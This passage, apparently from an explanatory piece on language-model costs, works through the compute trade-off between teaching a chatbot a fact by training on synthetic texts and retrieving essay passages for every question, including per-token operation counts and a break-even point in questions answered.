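The last column uses Han and colleagues' formula for computation, with a chatbot of 8 billion weights and a generator of 70 billion weights for the synthetic texts. Each synthetic token then takes 188 billion operations, and each prompt token takes 16 billion.

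Three passes over the essays take little compute but probably wouldn't teach the model the repair date, so only the second row describes a real alternative to retrieval. At 100 questions a day, the chatbot would take more than four years to reach 156,000 questions. Each retraining to add or correct facts would raise that threshold. Commercial prices could raise or lower it, since they don't follow computation exactly.

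Training on one chosen fact takes almost no compute. Twenty-four texts of 50 tokens each total 1,200 tokens, less than half the number that retrieval adds to a single question. But this saves no compute if the chatbot still retrieves passages for every question, as it would need to for the other details in her essays.
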